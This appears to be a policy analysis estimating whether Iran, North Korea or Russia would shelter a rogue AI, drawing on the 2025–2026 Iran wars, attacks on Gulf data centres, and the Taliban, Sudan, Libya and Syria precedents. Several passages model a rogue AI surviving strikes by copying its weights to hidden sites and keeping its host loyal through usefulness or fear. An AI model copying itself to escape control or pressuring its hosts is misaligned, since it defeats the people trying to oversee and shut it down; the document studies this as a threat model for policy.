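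In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, missile bases and air defences, and killed commanders and scientists. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of the largest conventional bombs in existence on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. The war lasted twelve days and killed about 1,000 people in Iran. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people.

Inspectors could no longer account for roughly 440 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched close to weapons grade, although President Trump declared the country's nuclear programme obliterated. Iran might have moved the uranium before the strikes.

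The second war began on 28 February 2026 with hundreds of American and Israeli strikes. The targets went well beyond nuclear sites, and American officials at times spoke of changing Iran's government. Iran attacked Israel and the Gulf states and obstructed the Strait of Hormuz. Thousands of Iranians had died by the time the two sides agreed to a ceasefire in early April, and counts for the whole war range from about 3,400 to 7,650.

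The June memorandum reduced the fighting for only a few weeks. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes the usual pattern of the truce, in which Iran hit a commercial ship, the United States replied with limited strikes, and Iran fired at an American ally such as Bahrain or Kuwait. That pattern ended in the second week of July, when American forces attacked on two consecutive nights. On the second night they hit 90 targets, in more parts of the country than before. Iran said the strikes also destroyed civilian infrastructure, including two bridges.

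ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that the two sides were still exchanging strikes in early December, but had not returned to the intensity of the first weeks. American forces destroyed two Iranian mine-laying sea drones, on 29 November and 3 December. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Trump thought it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its attacks once it had a new government. He has also argued that the blockade makes further military action unnecessary.

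These wars show that the United States and Israel will bomb Iran over a danger that has not yet materialised, since Iran had no nuclear weapon. They also show how a war can hurt the attacker. The Pentagon put its own spending at $48.3 billion by November, fuel prices rose around the world, and many observers partly blamed the war for the Republicans' loss of Congress that month. A president considering another campaign would know this, and so may be less willing to accept retaliation than in February.

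### Data centres as targets

The 2026 war was also the first in which a country deliberately attacked commercial data centres, according to NDTV. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. All three went offline, and Kahn (2026) reports that banking and payments suffered.

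At the end of March, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets. Another drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day.

Iran lost computers as well. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a Tehran data centre belonging to the state-owned Bank Sepah. Hackers linked to Israel had claimed in June 2025 to have destroyed the bank's data. On 6 April an air strike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, Iran's leading engineering university. Sharif (2026) said it had lost servers and decades of research data, and Hearst (2026) reports damage to buildings that housed an AI centre. It is unclear whether the attackers were targeting the AI work, because they bombed about 30 universities during the war.

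So at least for Iran, the fourth step is not much of an obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no data centre above ground can survive hypersonic missiles, but slow and fairly cheap drones were enough in the Gulf. They estimate that building the largest data centres underground takes three to five times as long and brings the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A host could manage with a far smaller one. Iran and North Korea have long experience of tunnelling, and a few hundred servers would fit in an existing tunnel if engineers could get power in and heat out. The power lines and cooling equipment would still be exposed at the surface.

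### Why bombing may not remove the AI

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If a government spends weeks debating an attack, the AI has plenty of time to leave copies elsewhere.

Let s be the chance that an attacker finds and destroys any one copy. If there are k copies and each is an independent case, the chance of destroying all of them is

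sᵏ

If an attacker has an 80% chance of finding and destroying any given copy of the AI, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying every copy is 80% for one copy, 33% for five and about 1% for twenty. In practice the outcomes are not independent, because an informant who knows about one hiding place may know about several, while an attacker with poor intelligence may miss them all.

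The same attack would still reduce the AI's capacity. If the twenty copies run on equal shares of the host's chips, it destroys 80% of those chips on average, and export controls make them hard for a sanctioned country to replace. Bombing might therefore cut the system's output from the work of thousands of people to that of a few hundred, at least for a while.

*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the wide disruption from the Gulf attacks to physical damage at several sites at once. Cloud companies keep spare capacity at nearby sites in case one fails, but this failed when those sites were hit too. An attacker could do the same to a host with three or four data centres. However, the Amazon sites served customers who needed everything to work all the time, while an AI whose only goal is survival can wait out an outage.

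Iran's uranium is a useful comparison. Two wars wrecked the plants that enriched it, but Iran still refuses to give up its stock. AI weights are easier to move and, unlike uranium, can be copied to several places.

A government that expects the AI to survive an attack has less reason to attack, which lowers m. But if it attacks anyway, the host loses its buildings and power supply whether or not the AI survives, so M stays just as large. M may even grow, because a government that fails to destroy the AI might try to force the host to switch it off by bombing things the host values more.

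### How far nuclear weapons protect a host

No foreign government has treated Russia or North Korea the way the United States and Israel have treated Iran. Russia has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, and outside analysts estimate that North Korea has around 50. North Korea was a dangerous target even before it had a usable bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered striking its Yongbyon reactor, but thousands of North Korean artillery guns were within range of the Seoul area, where nearly half of all South Koreans live. North Korea also has defence treaties with both China and Russia.

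Nuclear weapons do not prevent every open attack. India's bombing of Pakistan in 2025 closely resembles a strike on a state hosting a rogue AI, because India accused a nuclear-armed neighbour of sheltering the attackers. Pakistan denied involvement, and the two sides stopped fighting after four days. Iran has fired missiles at Israel, which almost certainly has nuclear weapons. Ukraine bombs Russia routinely, and in June 2025 its drones destroyed strategic bombers at airfields thousands of kilometres from the border.

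In most of these cases, the attacker was already in a violent conflict and thought its strikes would stay below the level that might provoke a nuclear response. A strike on one isolated data centre might also stay below that level. But Kim could mistake the first missiles for an attack on himself or his nuclear command, which North Korea's 2022 law allows him to answer with nuclear weapons. Few American presidents would run that risk unless the AI was already killing large numbers of people.

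Russia's case is different because Ukraine is already fighting it and has little further retaliation to fear. Ukraine would probably attack if it learned where the AI was and thought the AI was helping the Russian army. Such an attack would add less to Russia's losses than it might seem, because Ukraine has a limited number of long-range drones and any it sends to a data centre cannot also hit a refinery.

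Sabotage is a more likely response to either nuclear power than a military strike. Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. The United States reportedly tried a similar worm against North Korea at about the same time but failed because it could not get the worm onto the isolated machines that ran the nuclear programme. A hosted AI could not be isolated in the same way if it needed to steal money or break into foreign networks. China and Russia could also cut off an AI in North Korea by closing the country's two known internet connections.

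Russia has many more connections, but it is not immune. American military hackers reportedly cut off a Russian propaganda company's internet access on the day of the 2018 US midterm elections. An AI that is good at hacking may also be good at defending itself, so it might be harder to sabotage than ordinary government computers. A clumsy attempt might also prompt it to copy itself abroad.

Sabotage discourages hosting much less than bombing does. If it works, the host loses the AI's services and some hardware, which lowers V, the benefit of hosting. It does not destroy bridges or power stations, so it adds little to M. A government that expects only sabotage might try hosting and see how long it lasts.

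### Where an attack would most likely stall

The percentages below are judgements about a scenario in which a government secretly hosts a large AI for a year, and the AI breaks into foreign companies and steals billions of dollars but kills nobody. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The figures cover only strikes by the United States or Israel, so the Russian column excludes Ukrainian strikes.

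| Step | Iran | North Korea | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovers the AI | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Proves that the government knows | 70% | 80% | 50% |
| Judges the threat grave enough | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has a target it can hit | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts the retaliation | 60% | 3% | 1% |
| Open attack after exposure (m) | 24% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Open attack within the year | 10% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |

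Other states would almost always stop short of attacking North Korea or Russia for hosting a rogue AI. Better intelligence would hardly change this, since even with certain proof, the chance of an open attack would be about 1% or less. Russia also has a fair chance of avoiding blame, because it could point to its many criminal hackers and private data centres.

No single step is enough to protect Iran from a strike. The most likely obstacle to a strike is that the attacker would not judge the threat grave enough, and that depends largely on what the AI does. If it shut down a hospital network and killed hundreds of people, the chance that an attacker judged the threat grave enough might rise to 90%, and the chance that it would accept Iranian retaliation to 80%. Then m would be about 58%. For North Korea, raising the same two figures to 90% and 10% gives an m of only about 6%. A host cannot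 be sure of controlling the AI, so it cannot be sure which of these figures applies.

### A country that is already being bombed

The 24% for Iran overstates how much hosting adds to the risk of strikes, because Iran may face a new campaign anyway. The idea of saturation is strongest here, because if American aircraft are already destroying everything on their target list, a data centre adds only one more target.

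Strikes vary in scale, however, and Iran in late 2026 is far from the maximum. In the hypothetical example below, a country loses 20 units over a year from limited strikes and 200 from a full campaign, the value given to M earlier. The added loss replaces mM in the rule for hosting.

| Position | If it refuses the AI | If exposed as a host | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At peace | 2% limited, 1% full | 20% limited, 10% full | 22 |
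| Under limited strikes | 70% limited, 25% full | 50% limited, 45% full | 36 |
| In a full war | 5% limited, 95% full | 1% limited, 99% full | 7 |

A country in a full war has little left to fear from hosting a rogue AI. A country under limited strikes has more to fear than one at peace, because its enemies already have forces in place and need only a reason to use them fully.

Iran is in the middle position. Dalga Khatinoglu, an analyst of Iranian affairs, said that a return to war could destroy the country's infrastructure (The Jerusalem Post, *US-Iran war not over, experts say, as Hormuz attacks continue*), which implies that much of it is still standing. Rajat Ganguly of Murdoch University in Australia thought that Tehran might have used the lull to strengthen its forces. If so, it has rebuilt some of what it could lose, although stronger forces might also make an attacker hesitate.

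Whether to resume the war also seemed to be a close decision. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Trump administration had discouraged the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, from attacking Iran again, but that Trump warned on 4 December that American strikes could resume if there was no lasting agreement. Discovering a rogue AI in Iran would strengthen the case for attacking. Israel might attack without waiting for American permission, as it did with the Syrian reactor.

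Iranian leaders may see it differently. If they are convinced that a full campaign is coming in the spring whatever they do, they are already in the bottom row. American threats can create this belief unless they come with a credible assurance.

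## What isolated governments did when they could still lose more

Some governments already under sanctions sheltered terrorists and sold nuclear technology whenever it suited them, while others gave up what foreign governments demanded. If isolation made governments indifferent to further punishment, they would all have acted like the first group. Later events usually show whether a government had more to lose, but it is much harder to tell whether the fear of losing it affected the government's decision.

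### The Taliban and Osama bin Laden

The closest precedent for hosting a rogue AI is probably the Taliban's protection of Osama bin Laden, whose organisation, al-Qaeda, attacked other countries and was never fully under Taliban control. The Taliban took Kabul in 1996 and soon ruled most of Afghanistan, but only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised their government. In August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. The United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and warned the Taliban that it would hold them responsible for any further attacks by bin Laden's network while they sheltered it.

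The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004) reports that in the summer of 1998 the Saudi intelligence chief, Prince Turki bin Faisal, got the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, to promise to expel bin Laden. When Turki returned in September, Omar refused to keep the promise. The two men shouted at each other, and Saudi Arabia suspended diplomatic relations.

UN sanctions followed a year later. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands That Taliban Turn Over Usama bin Laden* (1999) gives the text of the resolution, which the Council passed unanimously on 15 October 1999. Unless the Taliban surrendered bin Laden by 14 November, every state had to ban Taliban aircraft and freeze Taliban funds. The sanctions would end as soon as the Taliban complied. In December 2000 the Council added an arms embargo.

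The 9/11 Commission found that none of this had any visible effect on Omar, "who was unconcerned about commerce with the outside world". At the end of 1999 the Taliban's ministers voted unanimously to stand by bin Laden. Omar had at least one subordinate executed for opposing the policy.

Other states could have hurt the Taliban far more than these sanctions did. In June 1999 President Clinton suggested that Pakistan press the Taliban by using its control over their oil supplies and over Afghan imports through Karachi. The Pakistani prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, instead proposed a commando raid to capture bin Laden, but the plan for the raid ended when the army overthrew him that October. Pakistan kept giving the Taliban military help even after the UN embargo prohibited it. A little like China with North Korea today, Pakistan could do great damage by closing the border but had its own reasons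 not to.

In September 2001 the Taliban government had three diplomatic partners and no legal air links, but it still had a great deal to lose. On 11 September al-Qaeda, which it was hosting, killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Within two weeks the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had withdrawn recognition, and Pakistan had agreed to help the Americans. The bombing of Afghanistan began on 7 October, and by mid-December the Taliban had lost Kabul, their base in Kandahar and almost all their territory. They retook the country in 2021, but Omar had died in hiding eight years earlier.

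### Whether the Taliban misjudged the cost or accepted it

Before September 2001, Omar had good reason to underestimate the danger. The 1998 missiles killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and missed bin Laden. American officials then rejected a longer campaign, partly because the camps were too primitive to be worth such expensive weapons. When al-Qaeda killed 17 American sailors on the destroyer *Cole* in October 2000, the United States did not retaliate. It had warned the Taliban of military strikes but not of an invasion.

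*The Taliban File Part IV* (Elias, 2004), a collection of declassified American cables, reports that an American ambassador told a senior Taliban official in September 2000 that Washington "was not out to destroy the Taliban". The ambassador presumably wanted to make handing over bin Laden seem safe, but the assurance may also have made it seem safe to keep him.

The Taliban also overestimated their control over bin Laden, or at least overstated it. In November 1998 one of their officials told the Americans that bin Laden was under full control and could not commit terrorist acts. The Taliban then let him give an interview, supposedly to renounce terrorism, but he repeated his call to kill Americans. A government hosting a rogue AI could easily make the same promise and be just as wrong.

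One intelligence report quoted bin Laden as saying that Omar had given him a free hand to act in any country, but had asked him not to claim responsibility for attacks in Pakistan or Saudi Arabia. If that is accurate, Omar cared about foreign reactions enough to avoid offending the governments that supported him, although he discounted threats from a government that didn't.

Misjudgement explains much less after 11 September, when an American attack was plainly coming. Omar told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that the United States was more powerful than Afghanistan. He said he was weighing God's promise to protect the faithful against President Bush's promise to find the Taliban wherever they hid. According to VOA, he also said that if the Taliban had feared an attack, they would have given up bin Laden after the earlier strikes. This may have been bravado, but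 FDD's Long War Journal (2020) concludes that Omar refused to surrender bin Laden even when it meant losing much of the country.

Religion was probably not Omar's only reason. According to Democracy Now!, he told a meeting of clerics that the country's enemies wanted to destroy its Islamic system and that bin Laden was just one of their excuses. A leader who believes this has little to gain by complying, because he expects his enemies to find another excuse.

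Omar may also have feared his own people. Taliban officials told the Americans that Afghans would overthrow them if they expelled bin Laden, because tribal custom required them to protect anyone who asked for refuge. Elias points out that Taliban officials also said 80% of their colleagues and most Afghans opposed bin Laden's presence, so the claim was at least partly an excuse. If it was also partly true, expelling him would have put Omar in more personal danger.

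The most likely explanation is that Omar underestimated the punishment he would face until September 2001 and then accepted it. Earlier sanctions had not reduced his fear of punishment, because he had never cared much about what they took away. He cared about bin Laden's cause, and Long War Journal's *Mullah Omar and al Qaeda* (2009) describes how American officials noticed in 1998 that he was moving from Afghan concerns towards bin Laden's idea of a worldwide Islamic struggle. A rogue AI would not share a faith with its host, so it would have to keep the host loyal by being useful or frightening.

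A better offer might also have changed the outcome. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Pressed Taliban to Expel Usama bin Laden Over 30 Times* (2004), the Taliban suggested in October 1999 that a panel of Islamic scholars could try bin Laden, or that the UN or an organisation of Muslim states could monitor him. Neither idea met the American demand for a real trial. Two State Department officials proposed asking Saudi Arabia to pay the Taliban $250 million for him, but the White House counterterrorism chief, Richard Clarke, objected to giving them that much money, and the proposal went no further.

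### Sudan expels bin Laden

Bin Laden had moved to Afghanistan because Sudan no longer wanted him. He had lived in Sudan since the early 1990s, when the Islamist leader Hassan al-Turabi dominated its politics and, according to *Staff Statement 5* of the 9/11 Commission, the country had become a safe haven for violent extremists. The United States put Sudan on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1993, which brought economic sanctions. In June 1995 gunmen tried to kill the Egyptian president, Hosni Mubarak, during his visit to Ethiopia. The UN Security Council demanded that Sudan hand over three suspects. Sudan did not, and the Council imposed mild diplomatic sanctions that took effect on 10 May 1996. Bin Laden left later that month.

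Sudan's leaders seem to have hoped that expelling Osama bin Laden would improve their relations with the United States and their Arab neighbours. The 9/11 Commission reports that in late 1995 they were discussing his expulsion with the Saudi government, and that the American ambassador encouraged them. Saudi Arabia refused to take him back because it had revoked his citizenship. Sudanese officials later claimed to have offered him to the United States. The commission found no credible evidence for this, and the ambassador had no legal basis to ask for him because no American court had yet charged bin Laden.

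Sudan received little in return. The United States imposed a full trade embargo on Sudan in 1997, bombed a medicine factory there in 1998, and kept the country on its terrorism list until 2020. The UN did not lift its sanctions until September 2001, though the Security Council never carried out its August 1996 threat to ban Sudanese aircraft from foreign airports. Washington still objected to Sudan's civil war and to other militants on its territory, so another government might conclude that meeting one demand gains little while several others remain.

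Sudan's expulsion of Osama bin Laden in 1996 is only modest evidence that isolated governments still care about losing more. Sudan was much less isolated than North Korea is now, and bin Laden's usefulness to it was probably declining. Expelling him also moved the danger elsewhere. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit thought his move to Afghanistan was lucky, because the agency had contacts there. Bin Laden went on to plan the attacks of 1998 and 2001 from Afghanistan. A host that agreed to get rid of a rogue AI could similarly move the danger by letting it copy itself to another country.

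### Libya surrenders two suspects and its weapons programmes

Libya was under heavier sanctions. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people, and in 1991 Britain and the United States charged two Libyans. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, refused to hand them over. In 1992 the Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country, and in 1993 it froze some Libyan assets and banned sales of certain oil equipment to Libya. Libya could still sell its oil to Europe, so an oil embargo was the obvious penalty left to impose.

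Gaddafi handed over the Lockerbie suspects in April 1999, after seven years of UN sanctions. By then the sanctions were weakening, because African governments had announced in 1998 that they would stop observing the flight ban unless Britain and the United States compromised. Britain and the United States agreed to a trial under Scottish law in the Netherlands, and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, passed on their promise not to use it to undermine the Libyan government. The UN Security Council suspended its sanctions on the day the suspects arrived. Gaddafi gave way when he had a clear offer, although the pressure on him was easing.

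In December 2003, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's chemical weapons and early nuclear programme. Two months earlier, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya, and American troops had occupied Iraq since the spring. Analysts still disagree about whether fear of invasion or the prospect of ending American sanctions influenced him more. Either motive implies that he thought he still had a great deal to lose or gain. Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off the terrorism list in 2006.

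The reward did not last. When Libyans rebelled in 2011, NATO aircraft attacked Gaddafi's forces, and rebels captured and killed him that October. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), the political scientist Nicholas Miller lists Libya with Iraq, Iran and North Korea as countries that Washington punished even after they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes.

North Korea says it learned from Libya's example. Days after the bombing of Libya began, its Foreign Ministry described the 2003 agreement as a trick to disarm the country before invading it, and state media have repeated the point for years. The claim is convenient for a government that wants to keep its weapons. North Korea had also tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009, so the lesson confirmed a decision it had already made. Libya's programme was far from producing a bomb in 2003, and Gaddafi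 might not have had a usable weapon by 2011 even if he had kept the programme.

Libya's fate suggests that a government already hosting a rogue AI should not surrender it for a promise, but not that a government should take one in. The example may therefore make a hosting arrangement harder to end without making it much more attractive to start.

### What the Syrian reactor cost North Korea

North Korea's record offers more support for indifference to further penalties. When it helped Syria build a nuclear reactor, it had been under an American embargo for half a century and on the American terrorism list since 1988. However, construction probably began around 2001, so North Korea agreed to the project about five years before it faced any UN sanctions.

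North Korea's motive for helping Syria build a reactor was most likely money. It presumably expected the project to stay secret, since Syria also had strong reasons to keep quiet. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, President Bush warned that he would hold it fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to anyone, but the work in Syria continued. Israeli aircraft "partially disabled" the reactor in September 2007, according to RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025), and Syria demolished what was left.

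North Korea lost a customer but almost nothing else when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in September 2007. A month later, it agreed with the United States and four other countries to disable its own reactor at Yongbyon in return for fuel and an easing of sanctions. In April 2008 the United States published its evidence that North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor. It still removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism that October, and did not put it back until November 2017.

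In 2008 Washington could have punished North Korea by stopping the fuel deliveries or keeping it on the list of state sponsors of terrorism. It did neither because it wanted to save the agreement on Yongbyon, the nuclear complex that had produced the plutonium for North Korea's bombs until it was shut down in 2007. The case is therefore poor evidence that North Korea had nothing left to lose, and much better evidence that it can escape punishment for a grave offence when the United States wants something else from it more.

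Kim Jong Un could reasonably expect the same if he hosted a rogue AI during talks about his nuclear weapons. But the reactor that Israel bombed was in Syria, while a data centre in North Korea would expose Kim's own territory to attack.

### North Korean troops in Russia's war

In October 2024 North Korea began sending soldiers to fight for Russia. About 11,000 had arrived by the end of the year, mostly in Russia's Kursk region, where Ukrainian forces had seized territory that summer. UN resolutions already banned North Korea from exporting arms and from most military cooperation with other countries. North Korea could expect little further punishment from the UN, because Russia could veto new sanctions.

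The new penalties were slight. The United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea sanctioned North Korean generals and officials, most of whom probably had no money or travel plans there. China described the deployment as a matter for Russia and North Korea and did not openly punish North Korea for it. South Korea suggested it might send weapons directly to Ukraine but did not. The United States allowed Ukraine to fire long-range American missiles into Russia, partly in response to the North Korean troops, but that decision mostly hurt Russia.

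North Korea's main loss from sending troops to fight for Russia was the lives of its soldiers. In September 2025 South Korea's intelligence service estimated that about 2,000 had died. The service had earlier estimated that Russia was paying around $2,000 a month for each soldier, or $264 million a year for 11,000 soldiers. North Korea also gained combat experience, Russian military technology and a claim on Russian fuel and food.

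The deployment is the best example of saturation. Western governments had so little trade or finance left to withhold that they responded to a major new offence only by adding names to a sanctions list. In the rule for hosting, the deployment added almost nothing to S, the term for sanctions and condemnation, and caused no visible increase in lost trade.

In that deployment, though, Kim was helping Russia, a nuclear-armed member of the Security Council that paid him and protected him from the UN. A rogue AI could pay him too, but it could not veto UN resolutions, and Russia might not use its veto to protect an AI that also endangered Russian computers.

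Kim also seems to have been careful about how he took part, which suggests that his government still cared about foreign reactions. North Korea first dismissed the reports as rumours. It admitted the deployment only in April 2025, when Russia said it had retaken Kursk, and justified it under the mutual defence treaty the two countries had signed the previous June. That was easier to do because most of the fighting by North Korean troops up to then had been on Russian soil.

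### Miller's study of threats and penalties

Famous cases may give a misleading impression of how well threats work. Miller (2014) tried to correct for this in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* by including governments that never began a nuclear weapons programme. He compared countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 to see which ones did, compiled a new data set of American sanctions against such programmes, and examined South Korea and Taiwan in detail.

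In the late 1970s Congress passed laws requiring penalties for countries that pursued nuclear weapons, which made the threat of sanctions believable. Miller reasoned that after this change, the countries with the most to lose should be the least likely to start a programme. He judged how much each had to lose by how much its economy and security depended on the United States.

The results supported him. After the change, countries that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to start programmes, and the governments that did were isolated. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

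Sanctions worked much less well once a programme had started. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) report in *Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of Miller's later book, that sanctions stopped only three of 22 programmes already under way (14%). The failures included South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea.

The threat of sanctions can be effective even when the sanctions themselves look useless. Suppose 30 governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 20 of them. The other ten go ahead, and sanctions persuade one of those to stop. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed gives one success in ten, even though the policy stopped 21 of the 30 governments.

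According to Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, the dissertation behind the article, a credible threat of sanctions can still stop an existing nuclear programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being sanctioned. Taiwan had started its programme before the new laws and gave it up under American pressure. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down when the penalties did more damage than they had expected.

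Other changes may account for some of the decline in new programmes. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, notes that exporting countries formed a group in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of nuclear equipment, so governments may have found a bomb harder to build as well as riskier. Matthew Fuhrmann suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain part of the effect, although Miller found a similar pattern after accounting for treaty membership. Even so, Saunders and colleagues mostly accept that the threat of sanctions made a real difference.

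The study suggests that American threats may not stop North Korea, Iran or Russia from hosting a rogue AI, because they are the kind of isolated state that went ahead anyway. But Miller also found that threats work best before a government decides to act. No government is known to have hosted a rogue AI, so other states could still make their threats in time.

Dependence on China might deter a government as dependence on the United States did. North Korea relies on Chinese trade far more than Taiwan ever relied on American trade, so by Miller's reasoning a credible Chinese threat should be powerful. But China has never announced a penalty for hosting a rogue AI and has no law requiring one, so a threat from China is about as believable as the American one was before Congress acted.

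### How far the comparisons go

Six decisions by four governments are too few to estimate a probability. They are also famous. Historians remember bin Laden's hosts because of what he did later, and a government that sheltered a militant for a few years without disaster would be unlikely to appear in a list like this.

Evidence of restraint is even harder to find. In 1999 Clarke noted that Iraq and Libya had both previously discussed hosting bin Laden, according to the 9/11 Commission. Iraq was then under some of the harshest UN sanctions ever imposed, so if heavily sanctioned states had nothing left to lose, it should have been willing to host him. Bin Laden never moved to either country. Fear of American bombing may have stopped the two governments, or, as Clarke's staff suspected, bin Laden may not have trusted secular dictators. Even if fear of punishment had prevented a dozen such arrangements,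 there might be no more evidence of them than this.

A terrorist, a reactor and a rogue AI also differ in ways that affect what a host can do once other states find out.

| | Handing it over | Hiding it | Copying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Laden | The Taliban could have delivered him in a day | Hard, because he wanted publicity | Impossible, though his followers could carry on |
| A reactor | The host can dismantle it in front of inspectors | The building is visible, but its purpose may not be | Takes years and scarce materials |
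| A rogue AI | The host can surrender machines but cannot prove that no copy is left | Possible in an ordinary data centre | Takes hours |

Libya's disarmament shows that equipment is easier to account for than information. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of Libyan nuclear equipment and documents to Tennessee, where experts could count the centrifuge parts. The smuggling network that had supplied Libya had also sold it plans for a bomb. Investigators later found electronic copies of bomb designs on network members' computers in Switzerland, and could not be sure who else had them.

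A government that handed over a rogue AI would face doubts about whether it had kept copies. If it expected other states to keep punishing it because they could not verify that the AI was gone, it would have less reason to hand the AI over. The decision to accept a rogue AI therefore matters more than the decision to accept bin Laden did, since the Taliban could have given him up at any time in five years.

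## An estimate for each country

Applying the rule for hosting to real countries requires every term to be in the same unit. The simplest choice is per cent of one year's national income, but it works badly for a ruler's survival, which is covered separately below. Every probability is the author's judgement. Many of the amounts start from published figures, but nobody has measured what hosting a rogue AI costs.

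One per cent of national income is about $340 million for North Korea, $3 billion for Iran and $27.5 billion for Russia. The North Korean figure is based on an estimate by South Korea's central bank, which put the North's 2025 income at $33.8 billion (The Korea Times, 2026). The bank works partly from intelligence reports (The Kathmandu Post, 2025), and United Nations statisticians have put the economy at around half that size.

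The IMF expected Iran's national output to be nearly $300 billion in 2026, according to Shabtab News (2026). Even Iran's recent growth is uncertain. The World Bank's *Macro Poverty Outlook* (2026) puts the economy's contraction in the year to March 2026 at 2.7%, while the IMF puts it at 0.9%. The Moscow Times' *Government Submits 3-Year Budget to State Duma* (2026) gives Russia's 2026 budget deficit as $88 billion, or 3.2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $2.75 trillion.

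### The values

Each cell gives a low, a central and a high value. T and R cover one year of losses after exposure, while M includes the cost of rebuilding.

| Term (% of a year's income unless marked) | North Korea | Iran | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: harm from the AI itself | 0.1 / 0.5 / 10 | 0.1 / 1 / 10 | 0.1 / 1 / 10 |
| S: added sanctions and condemnation | 0 / 0.1 / 0.5 | 0 / 0.2 / 1 | 0 / 0.1 / 0.5 |
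| T: lost trade and oil income | 0.2 / 1.9 / 10 | 0.5 / 1.5 / 3 | 0.1 / 0.4 / 2 |
| R: lost sanctions relief | 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.8 | 0.2 / 3.3 / 6.6 | 0.2 / 1.2 / 3.6 |
| m: added chance of strikes (judgement) | 0.1% / 1% / 6% | 2% / 16% / 50% | 0.1% / 0.4% / 2% |
| M: loss from strikes | 20 / 100 / 300 | 10 / 30 / 100 | 1 / 10 / 50 |
| Total after exposure, S + T + R + mM | 0.3 / 3.6 / 30 | 0.9 / 9.8 / 61 | 0.3 / 1.7 / 7.1 |
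| l: added risk to the leader, in percentage points (judgement) | 0.1 / 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 / 25 | 0.1 / 0.5 / 3 |

The central estimate of H assumes a 5% chance that the AI seriously damages its host. The damage would cost Iran or Russia a fifth of a year's national income, and North Korea half as much because it has fewer networked computers to disrupt. S is small for every country, since even after sending troops to Russia, North Korea faced little more than new names on sanctions lists. S is slightly higher for Iran because Washington is still looking for permissions it can revoke.

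**North Korea.** T combines two risks. The first is a one-in-five chance that China halves its trade with North Korea for a year. NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* puts North Korea's total trade in 2025 at $3.13 billion, and half of that is about 4.5% of national income. That figure is, if anything, too high as an estimate of the loss, because South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 4.5% in 2020, when the border closure cut trade by nearly three quarters. The second is a 5% chance that China stops supplying crude oil for several months, which would cost a fifth of national income. The expected losses are 0.9% and 1.0% of national income, so T is 1.9%.

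R, the value of ending the UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017, might be $2 billion a year, or 6% of North Korea's income, since the sanctions cost the country around $1.5 billion in exports alone. Exposure as a host lowers the chance of that relief by 10 percentage points. The chance of an open attack on North Korea after exposure, m, is estimated at 1%. The loss from an attack, M, is set at a whole year's income because a strike could start a war on the peninsula.

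**Iran.** Iran still trades despite the blockade. Al-Eqtisadiah's *تضخم إيران مرشح لبلوغ أعلى مستوى منذ 1980 مع اتساع كلفة الحرب* (2026) reports IMF forecasts that Iran will export $70.3 billion of goods and services this year, down from $112.7 billion, and import $73.4 billion. T is based on a one-in-four chance that China and Iran's neighbours reduce those imports by a quarter. Seaborne oil is counted only in R. The 3.3% for R represents the $10 billion that Iran would lose if exposure cut its chance of normal exports from 60% to 30%.

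The chance of an open attack on an exposed Iran was 24%, but Iran may face a new campaign even if it doesn't host the AI. If the chance of that is one in three, hosting adds only two thirds of the 24%, so m is 16%.

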